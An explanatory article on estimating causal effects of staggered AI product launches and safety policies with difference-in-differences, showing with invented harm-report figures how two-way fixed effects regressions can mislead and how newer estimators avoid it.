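# Estimating the causal effects of staggered AI safety policies and model releases

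## What a staggered rollout can show about cause and effect

A staggered rollout reaches different people or places on different dates. AI products often arrive this way, and so do the safeguards and laws that governments and companies apply to them. Researchers use the differences in timing to estimate the effect of a product, safeguard or law. Their usual method is difference-in-differences (DiD), which takes the change in an outcome among those who have it and subtracts the change over the same period among those who do not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method back to the physicians Ignaz Semmelweis, in the 1840s, and John Snow, in 1855, and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

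Suppose a company adds an AI image tool to its messaging app. Country A gets the tool in March and country B gets it in April. Reports of harmful images rise in both countries that spring, and a regulator asks how much of country A's increase was due to the tool.

The regulator would need to know how many reports A would have had in March without the tool, but A had the tool in March. Statisticians define two potential outcomes for every unit, where a unit is whatever receives the treatment (here, a country). Y_it(1) is the outcome for unit i in period t with the treatment, and Y_it(0) is the outcome for the same unit and period without it. The effect is Y_it(1) − Y_it(0). The data for A in March contain only Y_it(1), so the regulator has to estimate Y_it(0), the counterfactual, from other data.

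Most DiD studies aim at the average effect on the treated (ATT):

ATT = E[Y_it(1) − Y_it(0) | D_i = 1]

E stands for an average, and D_i = 1 restricts it to the units that got the treatment. The ATT is therefore the average effect in places like A. The effect may be different in a country where the company never launches, if people there would use the tool differently.

### Four numbers and three answers

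Here are invented figures for the two countries, in reports per million users.

| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (tool arrives in March) | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Country B (tool arrives in April) | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Gap, A minus B | 20 | 35 | +15 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the first row and puts the effect at 30 reports. That is right only if A would have stayed at 40 without the tool, but B, which still had no tool in March, rose by 15. A cross-section uses only the March column and puts the effect at 35. That is right only if A and B would have had the same number of reports without the tool, but A was already 20 ahead in February. DiD adds B's change to A's February figure, which gives 40 + 15 = 55 reports expected without the tool. A had 70, so the estimated effect is 15.

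Before-and-after comparisons of harm reports have gone badly wrong in practice. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 that linked generative AI to child sexual exploitation. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them, with no actionable information. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* examines the first half of that year, when NCMEC received 485,000 such reports, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 after scanning its training data for matches to known abuse material, and it said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. A change in the law can affect a count just as much. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase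 to the REPORT Act, which widened the duty to report.

General counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 as evidence of accelerating harm. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. Using a comparison country removes changes that affect both places equally, such as a wave of press attention, but not changes confined to A. If the company adds a "report this image" button in A along with the tool, the 15 extra reports include any that the button prompted.

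*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) estimates how AI tools changed the number of code submissions each developer at one company made per month. Developers who adopted the tools already differed from those who did not, so the study compares changes in output rather than levels. It measures how each developer's output changed after adoption and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

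An average effect also depends on how the observations are weighted. Baker and colleagues estimate how the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, affected adult deaths. With every county weighted equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in states that expanded the programme and by 9.1 in states that did not, which gives an estimated increase of about 0.1 when calculated from the unrounded figures. With counties weighted by population, the rises are 3.7 and 6.3, and the estimate becomes 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. Both calculations are correct, but the first estimates the effect in the average county and the second estimates the effect on the average adult. Researchers studying an AI tool launched in both India and Luxembourg would also have to choose whether to weight the countries equally or by population.

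### What has to be true

The estimate of 15 rests on three assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. With period 1 before the launch and period 2 after it:

E[Y_i2(0) − Y_i1(0) | D_i = 1] = E[Y_i2(0) − Y_i1(0) | D_i = 0]

The outcome levels in the two countries may differ by any amount, as long as the difference would have stayed constant without the policy. No test can confirm this assumption, because it involves an outcome that never happened.

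Research on AI and employment shows how this method can fail. Many studies compare occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in the exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022, and that wider economic forces contributed materially to the rise. Yet a regression in the same paper that ignores interest rates gives a large, highly significant effect of exposure after the launch. Whether AI has reduced employment among young workers is still an open question. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a relative fall in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, but its check on interest rates is too weak to rule them out as a cause. Part of the relative fall comes from growth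 in the comparison group, 30- to 49-year-olds in the same occupations, while the estimates for the young workers show no clear change in employment.

Estimates can also be biased when companies time a safeguard in response to the outcome. A company that introduces a safeguard right after an unusually bad month will probably see reports fall the next month even if the safeguard has no effect.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. In the invented figures, reports rose by 75% in both countries, from 40 to 70 in A and from 20 to 35 in B. If reports would have grown by the same *percentage* in both countries without the tool, A would have reached 70 anyway and the tool had no effect. If they would have grown by the same *number*, A would have reached 55 and the tool caused the other 15 reports. We can't tell from these four numbers which assumption is right.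 Baker and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a theory of the outcome that justifies the scale, and acknowledge that they will not always find one.

The second assumption, no anticipation, is that the treatment has no effect before it starts: Y_i1(1) = Y_i1(0) for every treated unit. New York's RAISE Act, which requires a few large AI developers to report serious incidents, applies from 2027. If a developer tightens its procedures in 2026 to prepare, a study that takes 2027 as the start will include that change in the "before" period and miss that part of the effect. Baker and colleagues describe a remedy for such cases, which is to date the treatment from the announcement.

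Early access distorts the baseline, as anticipation does. If 6 of A's 40 reports in February came from people testing the tool, the proper baseline is 34, A's rise is 36, and the effect is 21 instead of 15. The petition site Change.org tested its AI writing tool on an unknown share of users for 26 weeks before the full launch, so *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) leaves those weeks out of its estimates.

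The third assumption is that there are no spillovers, so a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, or Y_it(d_1, ..., d_N) = Y_it(d_i), where each d is one unit's treatment status. This is doubtful for the messaging app because people send images across borders. If people in A send their pictures to friends in B, and 5 of B's 15 additional reports in March concern those pictures, then B's reports would have risen by only 10 without the tool. The true effect in A is 20, and DiD understates it because it subtracts B's full rise of 15.

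### More than two dates

In a real rollout with many countries and months, units that first receive the treatment on the same date form a cohort, and researchers write G_i for unit i's starting date. Never-treated units stay untreated for as long as the data run, and by convention have G_i = ∞. Not-yet-treated units are untreated in period t but will start later, so G_i is greater than t. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates how blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, affected news publishers' web traffic. It compares publishers that blocked crawlers with those that never did and those that had not yet done so, and G_i is the week in which a publisher first added a block.

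A not-yet-treated unit can serve as a comparison only until it is treated. B can be compared with A in March, but from April B has the tool too. Unless some country C stays without it, the regulator gets only one month of clean comparison, which is too short to detect any harm that builds slowly. Reporting delays shorten that period further. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that records of AI incidents usually carry the date of the report, which can fall days or months after the event.

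With several periods, researchers can run an event study, which produces a separate estimate for each period before and after the treatment begins. Each estimate measures the change relative to the last untreated period, as *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) explains. If A had 36 reports in January and 40 in February, while B had 16 and 20, the January estimate is (36 − 40) − (16 − 20) = 0, so the two countries were moving together before the launch. The estimates after the launch show how the effect grows or fades. Estimates of zero before the launch make the assumption of parallel trends more plausible, but *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) warns that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real difference in trends. Parallel movement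 up to February also doesn't guarantee that the countries would have kept moving together in March without the launch.

For years the standard way to put all these units and periods into one calculation was the two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression:

Y_it = a_i + b_t + β·D_it + e_it

Y_it is the number of reports in country i in month t. a_i is a constant for each country and accounts for whatever makes A permanently higher than B. b_t is a constant for each month and accounts for changes that affect every country equally. D_it is 1 in the months when country i has the tool and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the estimated effect, a single number for all treated countries and months, and e_it is whatever remains unexplained. The invented figures fit the equation exactly if a is 40 for A and 20 for B, and b is 0 for February and 15 for March. A's 70 reports in March are then 40 + 15 +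 β, so β is 15, which matches the effect calculated by hand.

That match holds with two groups and two periods. With staggered dates and varying effects, β can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. However, *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) found that switching to newer estimators reversed the sign in only 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons from published economics papers.

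### How the timing of AI treatments varies

AI treatments differ in who sets the dates and in who is left untreated, and they call for different designs.

In some staggered rollouts, each unit decides for itself when to adopt. Publishers chose when to block crawlers, and developers chose when to take up AI tools. Both studies have many units, but a unit may have chosen its timing for a reason that also affects the outcome.

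Companies sometimes release a product region by region. Change.org gave its writing tool to the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus and colleagues found that the style and success of petitions had followed parallel trends in these countries before the release, so they used DiD for those outcomes. They could not use it for the number of people writing petitions, which had followed different trends across countries. Because writers in all four countries could also use ChatGPT and similar tools, their estimate is the effect of adding a built-in tool to whatever AI people were already using.

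A government may impose a treatment on a single jurisdiction, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. A study of such a policy has one treated unit, no matter how many people live in the jurisdiction.

ChatGPT's release reached most of the world at once and left no untreated country for comparison, so researchers look for differences in exposure instead. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where AI could easily do the student's work with courses where it could not, before and after the autumn of 2022.

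Finally, some treatments affect only a few companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that the incident-reporting duties in California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to just a few frontier AI developers.

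## Why the standard regression can give the wrong answer

With two countries and two months, the TWFE regression gives the same answer as DiD done by hand. Once there is a third month and country B launches too, the regression can make a harmful feature look beneficial. Economists have relied heavily on this regression. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 26 of 100 highly cited articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2015 to 2019 used it (*Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, 2021).

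Suppose a company releases an image feature in country A in month 2 and in country B in month 3. These figures, again invented, are harm reports per 10,000 users. Without the feature, reports would have risen by 1 a month in both countries.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, observed | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Country A, without the feature | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Effect in A | | 1 | 4 |
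| Country B, observed | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Country B, without the feature | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Effect in B | | | 1 |

The feature raised reports wherever and whenever people had it, and the three effects average (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. But a researcher has only the two observed rows, gets β = −0.5 from the TWFE regression, and would tell the regulator that the feature had slightly reduced harm.

*Why not two-way fixed effects*, a guide for people who run these regressions, points out that the error in the −0.5 estimate comes from which comparisons the estimator makes. In these figures, parallel trends holds exactly, nobody acts before the launch, and nothing spills over the border. The error isn't due to chance either, because a thousand more pairs of countries like this one would give −0.5 again. Adjusting the standard errors would not correct the estimate.

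### Using country A as the comparison for country B

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the TWFE estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period DiDs in the data. Each DiD compares a group that starts treatment between the two periods with a group whose treatment status stays the same. With A and B, there are only two such comparisons.

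Between months 1 and 2, A gets the feature and B does not have it yet:

(12 − 10) − (21 − 20) = 2 − 1 = +1

That is the true effect in A in month 2. Between months 2 and 3, B gets the feature. A's status doesn't change over those months, because A has the feature in both of them, and so the regression uses A as the comparison:

(23 − 21) − (16 − 12) = 2 − 4 = −2

B's rise of 2 is the common trend (1) plus the effect of the feature (1). A's rise of 4 is the common trend (1) plus the growth in the feature's effect on A, from 1 to 4 (3). Subtracting A's rise from B's removes the trend, but it also subtracts the harm that built up in A from the harm that began in B, which gives 1 − 3 = −2.

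The two comparisons have equal weight here, so the estimate is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Without the second comparison, it would be +1, which is correct for A in month 2. The economists Kirill Borusyak and Xavier Jaravel named comparisons of this second kind "forbidden comparisons".

In symbols, with Δ for the true effect in a given country and month, the forbidden comparison equals

Δ(B, 3) − [Δ(A, 3) − Δ(A, 2)]

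If A's effect had stayed at 1, the bracket would be zero and the comparison would give the right answer for B. A country that already has the feature can therefore serve as a comparison only if the feature's effect there has stopped changing.

Forbidden comparisons also occur in ordinary policy research. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) breaks down a TWFE estimate for US states that raised their minimum wages at different dates. Comparisons with states that had already raised theirs carry about 20% of the weight and average −0.006, while comparisons of treated with untreated states carry about 57% and average +0.006. Some of that difference may be real, since the two sets of comparisons cover different states and lengths of exposure, but the pooled coefficient mixes them anyway. Economists disagree about how often such mixing changes a study's conclusion.

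### Where the negative weights come from

A second calculation also gives −0.5 and shows the weight each true effect receives in the estimate. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) derives this calculation and illustrates it with the same three effects of 1, 4 and 1.

A standard result about regressions, the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, says that β depends only on the part of the treatment indicator D that the country and month constants cannot account for. When every country has data for every month, that part is

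D̃_it = D_it − (country i's mean of D) − (month t's mean of D) + (overall mean of D)

A has the feature in two months out of three, so its mean is 2/3, and B's is 1/3. The monthly means are 0, 1/2 and 1, because neither country has the feature in month 1, one has it in month 2 and both have it in month 3. The overall mean is 1/2. For A in month 2, then, D̃ is 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3. For A in month 3 it is 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6. All six values are:

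| D̃ | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Country B | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |

β is the sum of D̃ times the observed outcome, divided by the sum of the squares of D̃, which is 1/3. Dividing by 1/3 multiplies every entry by 3, so

β = −½(10) + 1(12) − ½(16) + ½(20) − 1(21) + ½(23) = −0.5

These multipliers add up to zero along each row and down each column. The permanent gap between the countries therefore cancels, and so does the common trend. Only the effects of the feature are left:

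β = 1 × Δ(A, 2) − ½ × Δ(A, 3) + ½ × Δ(B, 3) = 1 − 2 + ½ = −0.5

A fair average would give each effect a weight of 1/3. The regression gives the effect in A's third month a weight of −1/2, so greater harm in that month lowers the estimate. If that month's effect had been 10 instead of 4, β would have been −3.5.

The negative sign comes from fitting a straight-line model to D, which can only be 0 or 1. Roth and colleagues explain that the country and month constants amount to a prediction of D. For A in month 3, the prediction is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, which is more than fully treated. A's actual status is 1, so the regression counts A in that month as having received less treatment than expected.

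In any rollout, a treated unit gets a negative weight in a given month if the share of months it spends treated plus the share of units treated in that month exceeds 1 plus the share of all unit-months that are treated. A's weight in month 3 is negative because 2/3 + 1 is more than 1 + 1/2. Negative weights are most likely for early adopters late in the data, when almost every unit has adopted.

Jakiela (2026), in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects*, found that pattern in data on African countries that abolished primary school fees between 1994 and 2019. In the regression for school enrolment, 66 of the 277 treated country-years had negative weights. Four countries that dropped fees in the 1990s accounted for 44 of the 66, and none of them were from before 2006. Free schooling can raise enrolment almost at once, but the number of children who finish primary school rises only as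 new cohorts move through the grades. Jakiela therefore expects more bias in the estimate for completion. The estimated rise in completion was 7 percentage points and not statistically significant, compared with 20 points for enrolment.

Including untreated units reduces the problem. Suppose a country C never gets the feature and has 30, 31 and 32 reports. Adding it to the regression changes the weights to ½ for A in month 2, 0 for A in month 3 and ½ for B in month 3. None is negative, so the estimate can no longer have the wrong sign if all the effects have the same sign. But A's effect in month 3, the largest of the three, now has no influence, and β is 1, half of the true average. Forbidden comparisons still receive a sixth of the weight in Goodman-Bacon's breakdown of this case, so their presence alone does not show that any true effect has a negative weight.

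Researchers can compute the weights before looking at any outcomes, since the weights depend only on who had the treatment and when. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also propose a measure of how fragile an estimate is: the absolute value of β divided by the standard deviation of the weights (scaled to average 1). This is the smallest standard deviation of the true effects at which their average could be zero. For A and B it is 0.5/1.87, or about 0.27 reports. The actual effects of 1, 4 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.41, about five times that, so even the sign of this estimate is unreliable.

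### Event-study regressions mix the months together

A single coefficient is a poor summary of an effect that grows, and an event study seems the natural remedy because it estimates each month separately. Researchers usually run it as a regression too:

Y_it = a_i + b_t + Σ β_ℓ · 1[t − G_i = ℓ] + e_it

ℓ counts months since the unit's own launch, so ℓ = 0 is the launch month and ℓ = −2 is two months earlier. The indicator 1[·] equals 1 when unit i is ℓ months from its launch and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out ℓ = −1, the last untreated month, because it is the baseline.

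For countries A, B and C, the regression correctly returns 0 for two months before launch, 1 for the launch month and 4 for the month after. It works because A and B respond in the same way, with an effect of 1 in the first month in both. *Estimating dynamic treatment effects in event studies with heterogeneous treatment effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2021) showed that when cohorts respond differently, the coefficient for one month picks up effects from other months.

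Suppose B launches with a stronger model and nothing else changes. The effect in its first month is then 6 instead of 1, and its reports are 20, 21 and 28.

| Months since launch | True effect | Event-study regression |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 (B) | −2 |
| 0 | 1 (A), 6 (B) | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 (A) | 4.5 |

The launch-month estimate of 3.5 is a fair average of 1 and 6. The estimate for the month after should be 4, because only A has a second month of exposure, but it also includes a tenth of the difference between B's launch-month effect and A's. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) works through a similar case, with early, late and never adopters over three periods, and finds that launch-period effects bias the estimate for the period after in the same way. It adds that this bias can be large, depending on the relative sizes of the groups.

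The estimate of −2 for the period before launch is more harmful, because a researcher who uses the early estimates to check parallel trends would reject a valid design. Before B launched, its reports rose by 1 a month, exactly as C's did and as A's would have done without the feature. The regression nevertheless shows B's reports rising faster than that before the launch, because the coefficient includes 0.4 times the difference between A's first-month effect and B's, and 0.4 × (1 − 6) = −2.

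The same leak can hide a real failure of parallel trends. Suppose B had 22 reports in month 1, so that its reports fell by 1 before the launch while C's rose by 1. The true difference is 2, but the regression adds the −2 from the leak and gives an estimate of zero.

In Sun and Abraham's general result, a coefficient's weights on effects from any one other month included in the regression add up to zero across cohorts. If every cohort had the same effect in that month, the terms would cancel, as they do in the original figures. If the effects differ, the terms don't fully cancel, and the early coefficients are no longer a valid test of parallel trends. Freedman and colleagues' hand calculation for an event study, which subtracts one country's change from another's, avoids this contamination as long as the comparison country is untreated in both months.

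Sun and Abraham also ran the regression on data from the US Health and Retirement Study, for 656 people who were first hospitalized in different survey waves. The regression estimated that their out-of-pocket medical spending had increased by $888 one wave after the hospital stay. Only two cohorts had data for that wave, and their separately estimated increases were $825 and $107, both lower than the regression estimate. The standard errors of these estimates range from about $650 to $910, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

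### When the regression is sound

TWFE recovers the average effect on the treated when all treated units start on the same date and the others never start, even if the effect changes over time. With only one starting date, the regression can't use an early adopter as a comparison for a late one. If B had never launched and its reports had been 20, 21 and 22, the regression would have returned 2.5, the average of A's effects of 1 and 4.

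With staggered dates, TWFE is sound if the effect is the same in every cohort and constant over time. The weights 1, −½ and ½ add up to 1, so if all three effects equal 3, the estimate is 3. Jakiela argues for this reason that negative weights are not a flaw in themselves. They are the correct weights for a model that assumes a single effect.

Two weaker conditions each make one version of the regression usable. If the effect is constant over time but differs between cohorts, the single coefficient is still an average of the cohorts' effects with no negative weights. For example, if the effect is 3 in A in both months and 1 in B, the estimate is 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which lies between the two effects but differs from the average of 2.33 over the three treated country-months. If instead the effect changes with time since launch but follows the same path in every cohort, Roth and colleagues show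 that the event-study regression is sound but the single coefficient is not. The original figures for A, B and C fit this second condition.

All of this assumes that each unit either has the treatment or doesn't. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that when units receive different amounts, the regression can fail even if they all start on the same date. Suppose a company launches an image tool on the same day in two countries, allowing each user two images a day in the first and one in the second. Each daily image adds 1 report in the first country and 3 in the second, so reports rise by 2 in the first and 3 in the second, beyond the common trend. The regression divides the difference in reports, 2 − 3, by the difference in allowances, 2 − 1, and estimates that each extra image *removes* a report. Studies that compare people more and less exposed to the same worldwide release can fail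 in the same way, because the less exposed group has also had some of the treatment.

### Why AI rollouts often break the conditions

Sun and Abraham give three reasons why effects can differ between cohorts: the units differ, some adopt early because they expect to gain more, and conditions change over calendar time. All three can apply to AI products, which also change after launch.

A company can replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name. D stays at 1 before and after the switch, so the regression can't separate the effects of the two models. Suppose the first model adds 1 report in A in month 2, and the upgraded model adds 4 in each country in month 3. The true average is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. TWFE gives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, because the upgrade in A cancels most of the effect of the launch in B. A researcher who knows the date of the upgrade can at least look for a jump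 on that date in the countries that already had the product. If the company never announced the change, the jump will look like an ordinary change in how people use the product.

Later cohorts may also start with a better model than earlier ones did. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, gives this as a reason to doubt that effects are equal across cohorts. Cursor and its underlying models were improving quickly, so projects that adopted later might well see larger effects. The same situation produced the false pre-trend in the event study above.

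People's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. Change.org's writing tool reached Australia eleven weeks after it reached the United States, Britain and Canada. A TWFE regression that included data from after the Australian launch would use the three earlier countries as comparisons for Australia, so any change in how their petition writers used the tool would affect the estimate for Australia.

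The regression can also overstate the effect of a safeguard that users learn to evade. Suppose a filter cuts harm reports by 4 in its first month but by only 1 in its second, because users have found ways round it. A gets the filter in month 2 and B in month 3, so the true effects are −4, −1 and −4, and their average is −3. TWFE gives −4 + 0.5 − 2 = −5.5, which makes the filter look more effective than it was in any month in either country. This happens because reports in A rise again in month 3 as the filter becomes less effective, and the regression uses that rise to estimate what would have happened in B without a filter. For a regulator deciding whether to rely on such a filter, overestimating its effect is more dangerous than underestimating it.

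Some harms build up because their causes stay in circulation. A fake image can draw new reports each time someone reposts it, and a model that learns from its users' data may repeat a mistake more often over time. When effects grow like this, a longer run of data can make the estimate worse, although more data normally helps. If the example runs for six months and the effect in each country keeps growing by 3 a month, the effects are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 in A and 1, 4, 7 and 10 in B. The true average effect rises to 6.3 reports. The TWFE estimate falls from −0.5 to −1.4, because both countries have the feature from month 3 onwards and each further month adds another negative weight on A.

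## Estimators that avoid the error, and what they still assume

With country C in the data, the TWFE regression estimated an effect of 1, half the true average. The same nine numbers are enough to recover all three effects exactly, as long as no country serves as a comparison once it has the feature.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (launch in month 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
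| Country B (launch in month 3) | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Country C (no launch) | 30 | 31 | 32 |

Take each country's change since its last month without the feature, and subtract C's change over the same months:

- A in month 2: (12 − 10) − (31 − 30) = 1
- A in month 3: (16 − 10) − (32 − 30) = 4
- B in month 3: (23 − 21) − (32 − 31) = 1

The average is 2, as it should be.

If C's figures were missing, there would be no way to tell how reports would have changed in month 3 without the feature, because A and B both have it by then. If reports would have risen by 1 from month 2 to month 3, the effects in month 3 are 4 in A and 1 in B. If they would have risen by 2, the effects are 3 and 0, and if they would have stayed level, the effects are 5 and 2. All three possibilities fit the observed figures exactly. The figures for A and B show the effect in A in month 2, but for month 3 they show only that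 A's effect is 3 larger than B's. The TWFE regression still produces a number from A and B alone, because it uses the assumption of a constant effect in place of the missing data.

Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, which uses data from a Hawaii health insurer that moved primary care providers to a new payment system in stages. Every provider in their sample had joined by 2018, so they estimate year-by-year effects only through 2017.

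### Group-time effects and how to average them

The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna turned these subtractions into a general method in 2021. They estimate a separate group-time effect, ATT(g,t), for each cohort g in each period t:

ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | G = g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | comparison units]

Period g − 1 is the cohort's last period before treatment. In the example, ATT(2,2) is 1, ATT(2,3) is 4 and ATT(3,3) is 1.

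The researcher can use only never-treated units for comparison, or every unit that is still untreated in period t. Under the second option, A's comparison group is B and C in month 2, but only C by month 3. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues note that not-yet-treated units may already be reacting to their upcoming treatment, while never-treated units may differ a great deal from the treated ones. For example, a country where a company never launches may have a hostile regulator or a tiny market. If people start reacting δ periods early, the researcher can move the baseline back to period g − δ − 1 and leave out comparison units within δ periods of their own launch.

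Sometimes parallel trends is plausible only among similar units. In Hawaii, 95% of the patients in the 2016 cohort had an urban provider, compared with 70% in the 2017 cohort. If doctor visits were changing differently in urban and rural areas, a simple comparison of cohorts would mix that difference with the effect of the payment system. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can model how untreated outcomes change with such characteristics, reweight the comparison units to resemble the treated ones, or do both. If it does both, the estimate is sound in large samples as long as either the outcome model or the weighting model is correct. The method still requires some comparison units of each kind. It could not have estimated the effect on the 2017 cohort in 2017 if nobody in the 2018 cohort had trained at a medical school in Hawaii.

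A rollout with ten cohorts over two years can yield more than a hundred group-time effects, so researchers average them. The three effects in the example have at least three reasonable averages:

| Method of averaging | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight every treated country-month equally | (1 + 4 + 1)/3 | 2 |
| Average within each country, then across countries | (2.5 + 1)/2 | 1.75 |
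| Average within each month since launch, then across those months | (1 + 4)/2 | 2.5 |

In Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues' comparison of published estimators, John Gardner's two-stage estimator uses the first weighting, Callaway and Sant'Anna's uses the second, and Sun and Abraham's uses the third. Two correct programs can therefore produce different overall effects from the same data. A regulator who wants the total harm so far needs the average from the first weighting, because multiplying it by the number of treated country-months gives that total.

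Sun and Abraham, who found that event-study regressions mix the months together, proposed a repair within the regression. Each cohort gets its own coefficient for each month before and after launch:

Y_it = a_i + b_t + Σ_g Σ_(ℓ≠−1) α_(g,ℓ) · 1[G_i = g] · 1[t − g = ℓ] + e_it

The sum over g leaves out the never-treated units, which makes them the comparison. If there are none, the last cohort to start takes their place, and the researcher drops the periods after it starts. The effect ℓ months after launch is then a weighted average of the cohorts' coefficients:

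β_ℓ = Σ_g α_(g,ℓ) × (cohort g's share of the treated units observed at ℓ)

Sun and Abraham's method is called the interaction-weighted estimator because it weights cohort-by-month interactions. In the earlier case where B launched with a stronger model, it returns the correct values of 0, 3.5 and 4, so the false pre-trend disappears. It gives the same group-time effects as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with never-treated comparisons if there is a never-treated group, no data are missing and the model has no covariates.

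### Predicting the missing outcomes

Another approach is to predict what each treated unit's outcome would have been without the treatment. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2024) do this with a three-step imputation estimator.

1. Fit the model Y_it(0) = a_i + b_t using untreated observations only. In the example there are six: A in month 1, B in months 1 and 2, and C in all three. With b set to 0 in month 1, the country constants are 10, 20 and 30, and the constants for months 2 and 3 are 1 and 2.
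2. Add the constants to predict the missing outcomes. The predictions are 11 and 12 for A in months 2 and 3, and 22 for B in month 3.
3. Subtract each prediction from the observed outcome, τ_it = Y_it − (a_i + b_t), and average the differences. They are 1, 4 and 1.

The formula resembles TWFE, but treated outcomes don't affect a or b, so the growing effect in A can't distort the prediction for B. The constant for month 3 comes entirely from C, so without C the second step would fail for that month. With real data, each τ_it also includes that unit's random variation for the month, so only averages over many units are informative.

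Gardner's version runs two regressions, the first of which is the same as in step 1. For the second, the researcher subtracts the fitted constants from every outcome, treated or not, and regresses what is left on the treatment indicator. In the example, 0 is left for each untreated observation and 1, 4 and 1 for the treated ones, so the coefficient is 2. An ordinary standard error from the second regression would be too small, because it leaves out the error in estimating the constants. Gardner's method accounts for the error in both regressions.

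The econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge argues that TWFE itself is sound and that researchers have given it the wrong equation. His extended TWFE replaces the single coefficient β with one coefficient for each cohort in each treated period:

Y_it = a_i + b_t + Σ_g Σ_(s≥g) τ_(g,s) · 1[G_i = g] · 1[t = s] + e_it

For A, B and C, the three coefficients are 1, 4 and 1. Extended TWFE and imputation give identical averages when the data are complete and there are no covariates. But the extended regression has no coefficients for the periods before treatment, so it cannot be used to check whether the groups were already diverging.

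### Treatments that end, and stacked data

Companies withdraw features and governments lift bans, but the methods of Callaway and Sant'Anna and of Sun and Abraham assume that a treatment never ends once it has begun. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille designed their estimator for treatments that switch on and off. It compares units that switch between two consecutive periods with units that had the same status beforehand and kept it:

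- Switching on: (mean change among units that switch on) − (mean change among units that stay off)
- Switching off: (mean change among units that stay on) − (mean change among units that switch off)

The final estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how many units switched each way. Suppose a company withdraws a tool from country D but leaves it in country E, and reports then fall by 2 in D and rise by 1 in E. The estimate is 1 − (−2) = 3, which means the tool had been adding 3 reports in D.

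This calculation uses an already-treated country as a comparison, so it requires a second version of parallel trends: reports *with* the tool would also have changed by the same amount in D and E. It also requires the effect to stop when the tool is removed. If people keep reposting old images, D's reports will fall too little and the estimate will be too small.

For A, B and C, the original estimator gives 1, because it measures effects only in the period when a unit switches and so omits A's effect of 4. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille later extended it to longer periods.

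Stacked DiD runs an ordinary regression on rearranged data. For each cohort, the researcher builds a small dataset containing that cohort and its clean comparison units in the months around its launch. The researcher then stacks the datasets and runs one event-study regression with separate unit and period constants for each dataset, so early adopters never serve as comparisons for later ones.

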